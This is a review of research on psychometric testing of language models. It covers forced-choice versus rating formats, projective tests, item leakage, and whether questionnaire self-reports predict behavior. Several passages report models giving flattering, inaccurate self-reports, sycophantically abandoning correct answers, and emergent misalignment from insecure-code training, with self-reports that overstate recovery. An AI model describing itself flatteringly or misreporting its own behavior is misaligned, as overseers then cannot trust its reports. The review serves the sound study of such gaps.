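Li, Shi and colleagues, in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, compared forced choice with rating scales in six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but did not match the statements for desirability as closely as later work. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (February 2026), Okada, Furukawa and Bunji built a questionnaire from statements matched this way. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate, on a scale from 1 to 9, how desirable each of 100 IPIP statements would be in an adult, with 30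 ratings per model. In a separate check on 100 adjectives, each model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with human ratings.

A computer search then selected 30 pairs in which the two statements were about different traits and as close as possible in desirability. For example, "Am the life of the party" (6.47) was paired with "Enjoy wild flights of fantasy" (6.45). The largest desirability gap within a pair was 0.18, and the average was 0.03. Respondents answered on a scale from 1 (the left statement is much more accurate) to 7 (the right statement is much more accurate).

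Nine models took part: three sizes each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Each played 50 invented people with known levels of the Big Five traits. The models filled in the paired questionnaire and also rated the same 60 statements one at a time, once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to make a really good impression. For each character and trait, Okada and colleagues calculated the shift

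Δ = score when making a good impression − honest score

and divided the average shift by its standard deviation across the 50 characters:

d_z = mean(Δ) / SD(Δ)

They reversed the sign for neuroticism so that a positive value always means a shift toward the desirable end. d_z is the average shift divided by its standard deviation, so an average of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.6 give a d_z of 1.5. They regard d_z values up to 0.2 as negligible and values above 0.5 as a reason not to use the scores.

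With ratings, the shift was positive for all 45 combinations of trait and model, and mostly large. With matched pairs, it was much smaller on average in every model, typically negligible to moderate, though some models still had a noticeable bias.

A questionnaire could also achieve this by producing meaningless scores, so the researchers checked how well scores from the honest answers matched the characters' assigned trait levels. Ratings usually matched them better than the paired format did. For most models, the paired scores still had a correlation of at least 0.50 with the assigned levels, which Okada and colleagues consider acceptable. The paired format was at a disadvantage because it collected only 30 answers, compared with 60 for the ratings.

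The smaller number of answers could also explain part of the reduction in measured bias. Fewer answers make scores noisier, which increases SD(Δ) and so reduces d_z even if the average shift stays the same. If the standard deviation in the example rose from 0.6 to 1.8, d_z would fall from 1.5 to 0.5. Noise can't be the whole explanation, since the average profiles of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also moved less with pairs.

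### What matched pairs can't register

Forced-choice scores can mislead when compared over time, because the traits share a fixed total and a gain in one lowers the others. Suppose each of 30 pairs gives one point to the trait whose statement the model prefers. A model without preferences gives each of the five traits 6 points. If its successor prefers the agreeable statement in all 12 pairs that contain one, agreeableness rises to 12 and the other four traits fall to an average of 4.5. The successor would seem less conscientious, although only its agreeableness has changed.

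Okada and colleagues avoid such totals by using a statistical model of how respondents compare statements. Each statement has an appeal, which is the respondent's trait level θ multiplied by the statement's sensitivity a, with a minus sign for reverse-keyed statements. The answer depends on the difference in appeal:

η = (appeal of right statement − appeal of left statement) / √2

This separates the traits better but doesn't remove a limit of the matched pairs. In all 30 pairs, either both statements describe the desirable end of their traits or both describe the undesirable end. For example, "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure" are both rated 9.00. If a model becomes 0.5 points more agreeable and 0.5 points less neurotic, and both statements have a sensitivity of 1, both appeals rise by 0.5 and η stays the same.

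The questionnaire therefore barely detects an equal shift in all five traits toward the desirable end. This removes flattery of this kind from the scores, but it would also remove a real improvement. Cadei and Internò reported a trend close to such a shift, with agreeableness and conscientiousness rising and neuroticism falling, so a flat forced-choice score across generations would not refute it. The limit may also partly explain the weaker recovery, because the invented characters, like real people, tended to have several desirable traits together.

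The study also tested assigned characters rather than the models' default profiles, so it shows how well each format recovers a personality described in the prompt. A model answering as itself has no known true profile to recover. Each developer's models came from a single generation, so the study can't show how the format performs on a newer one. A statement's desirability may also differ between an adult and a chatbot. "Talk to a lot of different people at parties" and "Am easy to satisfy" are matched in desirability for a person, but a model that says it doesn't attend parties has an obvious choice between them.

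Position preference also remains, as does familiarity, since all the statements come from a public questionnaire. Didenko and colleagues cite a study by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 picked the same position up to 91.67% of the time, and only averaging over 32 versions of the prompt solved the problem. They also quote a warning from survey research that forced choice "may substitute one type of response effect for another".

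Changing the format doesn't always change the conclusions. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), GPT-5.4 played 50 characters in 500 scenarios and chose among three ways of handling emotions, then rated all three in a second run. Every significant correlation between the characters' personality and their strategies kept the same direction when the format changed. This supports comparisons between characters, but doesn't show whether a model's average level is right.

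### Projective tasks

In a projective test, people describe what they see in an inkblot, tell a story about an ambiguous picture or complete a sentence, instead of answering direct questions. A psychologist then interprets their responses. *GenPT*, from June 2026, adapts three such tests for models that play characters. It uses 28 ambiguous scenes and 13 inkblots made with image generators, along with 97 sentence openings. One model responds to a selection of these, and a second model scores the responses and then estimates the character's traits or mental state.

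GenPT uses new pictures because models seem to recognize the old ones. Given a picture from the Thematic Apperception Test, a classic storytelling test, Gemini named the test, gave a card number and described common interpretations. But this is only one picture, and Gemini's reply also mentioned GenPT by name. The model evidently had information about the project from somewhere, so this was not a clean test of what it had learned in training.

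The researchers then tested whether framing the session as a job interview or as confidential counselling changed the results. They calculated the share of changed answers that moved in the more common direction, where 0.5 means an even split. On a questionnaire about suicidal thoughts, this share was 0.71 for the job interview and 0.88 for counselling, both toward appearing healthier. With GenPT, using Qwen3-8B as the scoring model, the shares were 0.56 and 0.60, and the two framings moved the results in opposite directions.

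GenPT therefore showed less systematic bias, but it was also far less consistent. Agreement between the framed and neutral sessions, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.67 and 0.79 for the questionnaire but ranged from −0.42 to 0.05 for GenPT across three scoring models. Nearly random results would also show little systematic bias.

Accuracy was poor for both methods. The questionnaire identified the level of suicidal thoughts correctly for 3 of 15 characters, and GenPT did so for 6, 4 or 1, depending on the scoring model. Random guessing among the four levels would get 3.75 right on average. For depression, the questionnaire got 2 right and GenPT got 3 to 6. On the Big Five, the questionnaire was more accurate, at 37% against 24–33% for GenPT.

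All three scoring models scored the same responses from the character, so the range from 6 correct to 1 came entirely from the scoring. Anyone who uses such a test across model generations has to keep the same scoring model, unchanged, because an update to it could look like a change in the model under test. Even when the pictures are new, a model can still recognize an inkblot test and may have learned what psychologists look for.

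### How long new items stay new

An item is new only to models whose training text ends before the item becomes public. Most developers of new tests publish their items so that others can check and reuse them. TRAIT's questions, GenPT's pictures and the scenarios of Didenko and colleagues are all online, and Okada and colleagues print their 30 pairs in full. A model with a training cut-off in June 2026 could have trained on TRAIT, which came out in 2025. GenPT asks others not to train on its pictures, but this won't stop automated web crawlers from collecting them.

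The aging of new items is most harmful when comparing a model that predates their publication with one that doesn't. Only the newer model has then been exposed to the items, which were meant to rule out such a difference in exposure.

Keeping items secret delays their memorization, but it prevents anyone outside the team from judging whether the items measure what the team says. Secrecy is also hard to maintain with commercial models, because every test sends the items to the developer's servers. Even when maintained, secrecy protects only against memorization, since a model can still infer what a secret item measures.

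Researchers who rotate forms use a new set of items for each release and publish the old set afterwards so that others can check the work. However, two sets are rarely equal. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) divided a 57-item value questionnaire into three parallel blocks and gave all of them to 100 people. The blocks passed every test of equivalence within half a point, but the average scores on two blocks still differed by up to 0.37 points. If successive generations of a model took different blocks, a gap of that size could be mistaken for a change in values.

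Anchor items, which appear in both forms, can correct for this. Suppose the older model scores 3.5 on form A and the newer one scores 3.9 on form B, and they average 3.5 and 3.6 on the five items the forms share. The shared items suggest that the real change is 0.1 and that the other 0.3 points come from form B being easier to agree with. But those five items have been in use the longest and are the most likely to have leaked. If the newer model has learned answers to them, the 0.1 may come from familiarity. Psychologists remove anchors that behave differently from the rest and recalculate, but this requires many more than five anchors.

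A panel of older open-weight models would provide a stronger link. Researchers would run both forms on, for example, twenty frozen models on their own computers, so the items stay private and the models can't learn from them. If the panel scores 0.3 points higher on form B than on form A, the newer model's 3.9 on form B corresponds to 3.6 on form A. This method uses every item on both forms instead of five, and researchers can repeat it for each new form. It still assumes that form B raises the newer model's score by the same amount as the panel's. That assumption becomes less safe as new models differ more from the old ones.

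## Whether questionnaire scores predict what models do

Even if researchers reword the items or change their format, they still only have a model's answers to a test. They can compare those answers with how the model behaves outside the test. If a new version of the model scores higher on agreeableness and also treats users more considerately, its disposition has probably changed. If only the score has risen, familiarity with the questionnaire or a different answer style is the more likely cause.

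If questionnaire scores change but a behavioral test shows no change, it becomes less likely that the model's disposition changed and more likely that only its way of answering did. The size of this effect depends on how well the test detects real changes. Suppose the two explanations start out equally likely, and the test wrongly shows a change 5% of the time. If it detects 60% of real changes, a negative result lowers the probability of a changed disposition from 50% to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.95), or about 30%. If it detects 90%, the probability falls to about 10%.

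Researchers check behavior in several ways. They can have people rate a model's outputs, which captures what users notice, but raters often disagree. Other language models can do the rating more cheaply, but they may share biases with the model they rate. Researchers can also count a model's choices in a task, such as how often it gives up a correct answer under pressure. This needs no raters, but the task may have little to do with the trait. They can also measure the probability a model assigns to prepared replies to everyday questions, but the model might never write any of those replies, and many companies don't reveal the probabilities.

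### Probabilities of everyday replies

Song and colleagues compared questionnaire scores with reply probabilities in eight open-weight models. The replies came from Value Portrait, a data set of 104 real queries to chatbots and advice forums, each with five possible replies. In earlier work, 681 people filled in short questionnaires and rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking. A reply counts as agreeable, for example, if its ratings correlated at 0.30 or more with people's agreeableness scores. A model's reply-based agreeableness score is the average log-probability it gives to such replies.

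For each model, the researchers ranked ten values and the Big Five traits by score. Two questionnaires on the same subject produced similar rankings, with average correlations of 0.74 for values and 0.77 for traits. Rankings from questionnaires agreed much less with rankings from replies, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.31 for values and 0.11 to 0.26 for traits. The trait correlations are rough because each compares only five ranks. With the BFI-44, they ranged from −0.50 to 0.90 across individual models.

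People's questionnaire scores did predict which replies they identified with, so the two methods have something in common. But rating how closely a reply matches one's own thinking is also a self-report, and it doesn't show what a person would write.

Agreement improved when Song and colleagues reworded the questionnaire items to make the trait less obvious. The average correlation rose from 0.31 to 0.42 for values and from 0.26 to 0.46 for traits. We would expect this if recognizing the trait makes a model's answers less like its usual behavior.

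### Items written for language models

Human questionnaires might predict models' behavior poorly because they ask about experiences models don't have, such as going to parties. Contreras tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, writing 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. He derived five factors from the answers of 25 models. He also collected 2,500 replies to 20 ordinary user prompts. Three language models judged all the replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

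The table shows correlations across the 25 models. Its last column gives the reliability of the human ratings, where 1 would mean no noise.

| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
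| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | |

Noise in the ratings limits how high these correlations can be. The highest possible correlation between two measures is

√(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

The self-reports were highly reliable, so the limit on the correlation is about √0.62 = 0.79 for guardedness and √0.31 = 0.56 for verbosity. The verbosity correlation reached about 71% of its limit. The guardedness correlation was slightly negative, even though raters could see clear differences between models. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's self-reported guardedness was far below average, but people rated it slightly above average.

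Even the result for verbosity is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.70. Models' self-described verbosity also correlated only weakly with the number of words they wrote (0.12). The average across all five factors is more certain, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18.

Contreras wrote new items, which models can't have memorized, so memorization of human inventories can't fully explain why self-reports predict behavior poorly. Socially desirable answering could still contribute, since a model can tell whether an unfamiliar item describes a good assistant. The behavioral sample was also narrow, with four prompts for each factor. A model might refuse ambiguous requests more often than other models do without showing it on those four prompts.

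For responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings but only at 0.18 with people's ratings. A researcher who used only model judges would have concluded that the self-reports were fairly accurate.

### Tests of sexism, racism and morality

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, by Jung, Lutz and colleagues, examines attitudes with more obvious consequences. The researchers gave 17 models established sexism and racism scales, along with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. They then compared the scores with how the models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighborhoods to Black and white users, and gave advice on moral dilemmas.

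The scales correlated with one another much as they do in people. For instance, models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism (a correlation of 0.47). But the scores had weak or negative correlations with behavior. Within model families, larger models tended to score lower on racism but to favor white users more in their housing recommendations. A measure of this bias, which combines seven indicators of neighborhood prosperity such as income and unemployment, rose from 0.86 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to 3.21 for the 72-billion-parameter one.

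The racism scale clearly doesn't work as a warning of this gap, but a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a less biased model. The smallest Gemma 3 model had a gap of 0.01, perhaps because it had too little information about the neighborhoods to match them to a user's race. Part of the negative correlation may therefore come from differences in how much information the models had about the neighborhoods.

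A more basic problem is that the measure of sexism counts pronouns. It compares how often stereotypically male and female words appear in the letters, and its list of "communal" words, which count as female, includes "her" and "him" but not "his". Because "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", letters about women will contain more listed words even if the descriptions are identical. The models' ranking is also uncertain, because their scores were close together, from 1.42 to 1.75, with standard deviations of about 0.04 to 0.14 between runs. Behavior is a useful check on a questionnaire only if researchers validate the behavioral measure too.

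### What self-reports contain about the model itself

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar asked 12 models to predict their own behavior in nine evaluations. One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct exam answer when the user objects, separately for each exam subject. The researchers correlated the predicted and measured rates across subjects. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in on any subject, so its predictions could not be used to identify the subjects on which it did.

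The table shows the average correlation with a model's measured behavior for several kinds of prediction.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's report about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's report about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's report about "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
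| Other models' reports about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

A model's answers about itself were no more accurate than its answers about AI agents in general. Its answers about itself also matched other models' behavior almost as well as its own (0.25 against 0.27). Asking about "you" mainly made the predictions more flattering. Given only a description of the situation, models predicted rates of harmful behavior 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The newest large models' reports were not detectably more accurate than those of smaller models.

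Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models know in which situations they misbehave. Their result fits the concern that a new model version's questionnaire score may reflect what its training text says about AI assistants rather than how the model itself behaves. However, a model could fail this test and still report correctly that it misbehaves less often overall than its predecessor.

### When self-reports do predict behavior

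Psychologists have long known that broad traits only weakly predict particular acts. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore compared the Big Five with questions based on the theory of planned behavior, which predicts an act from a person's attitudes and intentions toward that act. For example, they asked whether a model intended to flip cards carefully in a particular card game, rather than whether it was cautious.

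The study tested 11 models on four tasks, covering risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias (stereotyped associations that a respondent doesn't state openly). For each model, it varied the temperature, random seed and instructions, and correlated self-reports with behavior across about 54 combinations of these settings. The model did the task either in the same conversation as the questionnaire or in a new one.

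| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Within one conversation, answers to specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behavior across three tasks, excluding the implicit bias task. This is comparable to results in people. The best Big Five traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07 on the same tasks. Self-reports can therefore predict behavior when the questions are specific and the model can still see its answers.

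For sycophancy, the link between questionnaire scores and behavior seems to come from sharing a conversation rather than from a stable disposition. Models described themselves fairly consistently whether the questionnaire and the behavioral test were in the same conversation or separate ones (correlation 0.59), but their behavior in one arrangement was unrelated to their behavior in the other (−0.02). Filling in the questionnaire apparently changed what they did next. In separate conversations, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, had a clearly positive overall correlation between scores and behavior.

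The honesty result is the best evidence that a self-report can reflect something lasting, although Kocielnik and colleagues call it provisional. Self-reports on implicit bias also had a lasting link to behavior, but in the wrong direction, since stronger stated intentions to avoid bias went with more biased answers. A score can therefore be related to behavior and still mislead anyone who takes it at face value.

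These results are compatible with the near-zero average that Contreras found. He compared different models and used varied prompts, while Kocielnik and colleagues compared one model with itself on the task the questions described. Researchers who want to track a model over time with self-reports should therefore ask about specific behavior and test that behavior in a separate conversation.

### Changes within one family

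Score changes within a model family may be meaningful even if scores correlate only weakly with behavior across models. The table gives invented scores for an older and a newer model from each of two developers.

| Model | Self-report | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A, older | 2 | 4 |
| Developer A, newer | 3 | 5 |
| Developer B, older | 4 | 2 |
| Developer B, newer | 5 | 3 |

Across the four models, self-report scores and behavior have a correlation of −0.6. Yet within both developers' model families, a one-point rise in the self-report score goes with a one-point rise in measured behavior. This can happen if each developer trains its models to describe themselves in a particular way, which shifts all of that developer's scores by a constant amount. The shift distorts comparisons between developers but cancels out when comparing two versions from the same developer.

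Song and colleagues compared changes in questionnaire scores with changes in behavior between four base models and their post-trained versions. Questionnaire scores for benevolence, universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and agreeableness rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 0.88 points on average. The corresponding scores from everyday replies rose in seven and fell in five, with an average change of zero.

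Post-training changed the replies in similar ways across the four pairs, but the pattern across all ten values didn't match the pattern in the questionnaires. The reply scores show only how a model's values rank against one another, so they wouldn't reveal a rise in all of them at once. Even so, this is direct evidence that post-training can raise questionnaire scores without a matching change in everyday replies.

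Large changes in behavior can show up in self-reports. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, narrow training that can make a model harmful in many other situations. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. Across all 15 versions, including the originals, the models' ratings of their own harmfulness correlated at 0.79 with the harmfulness of their replies.

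However, the self-reports overstated the recovery. After retraining, the average harmfulness of the models trained on wrong trivia fell from 0.71 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, while their self-ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The full-size model's behavior recovered almost completely, so the mismatch came from the two smaller models.

Some of this mismatch may come from the scoring, because Vaugrante and colleagues counted only the most harmful of ten replies to each prompt. A model that replies harmfully 10% of the time has a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten replies, so it can look quite harmful even if its claim to be mostly harmless is true. The changes were also far larger than those between ordinary releases, which makes them easier to detect in self-reports.

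Li, Shirado and Das (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, came closest to tracking both answers and behavior across released model generations. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o for bias by gender, race and political ideology. To measure explicit bias, they described a person's decision, such as evacuating before a flood, and asked which group the person probably belonged to. To measure implicit bias, they had each model invent 100 characters from each group and make decisions for them, then calculated the difference between the highest and lowest group rates of a decision.

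The more advanced models showed less explicit bias but more implicit bias, so anyone who looked only at the direct answers would have concluded that bias was falling. But the direct questions offered "unknown" as an option, and Li and colleagues left those answers out of the score, so explicit bias may have fallen only because the newer models chose "unknown" more often. Implicit bias may have risen because newer models are better at playing distinct characters, which would increase the differences between groups without making the models treat real users less fairly.

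Other studies have found a similar split between explicit and implicit bias. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) followed two small Llama 3.2 models through alignment training, which is meant to make answers safer and more helpful. Their explicit bias fell, almost to zero in the larger model, but implicit bias hardly changed. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) cites earlier work in which explicit bias fell and implicit bias rose as models grew larger. None of these studies used a personality inventory, but they show that a model's direct answers can improve while another measure of the same bias stays the same or gets worse.

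No one seems to have followed both a standard personality inventory and independently rated behavior over several released generations. Such a study would need more behavioral data than a comparison of models at one point in time, because a difference between two noisy ratings is noisier than either. If the ratings of both generations have reliability ρ and similar spread, and correlate at r across families, the reliability of the difference is

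(ρ − r) / (1 − r)

Contreras's ratings of guardedness had a reliability of 0.62. If the ratings of older and newer versions correlated at 0.40, the difference between them would have a reliability of only 0.37. Even a perfect self-report could then correlate at most √0.37 = 0.61 with the measured change. Collecting four times as many ratings per model would raise the reliability of the difference to about 0.70 and this limit to 0.84.
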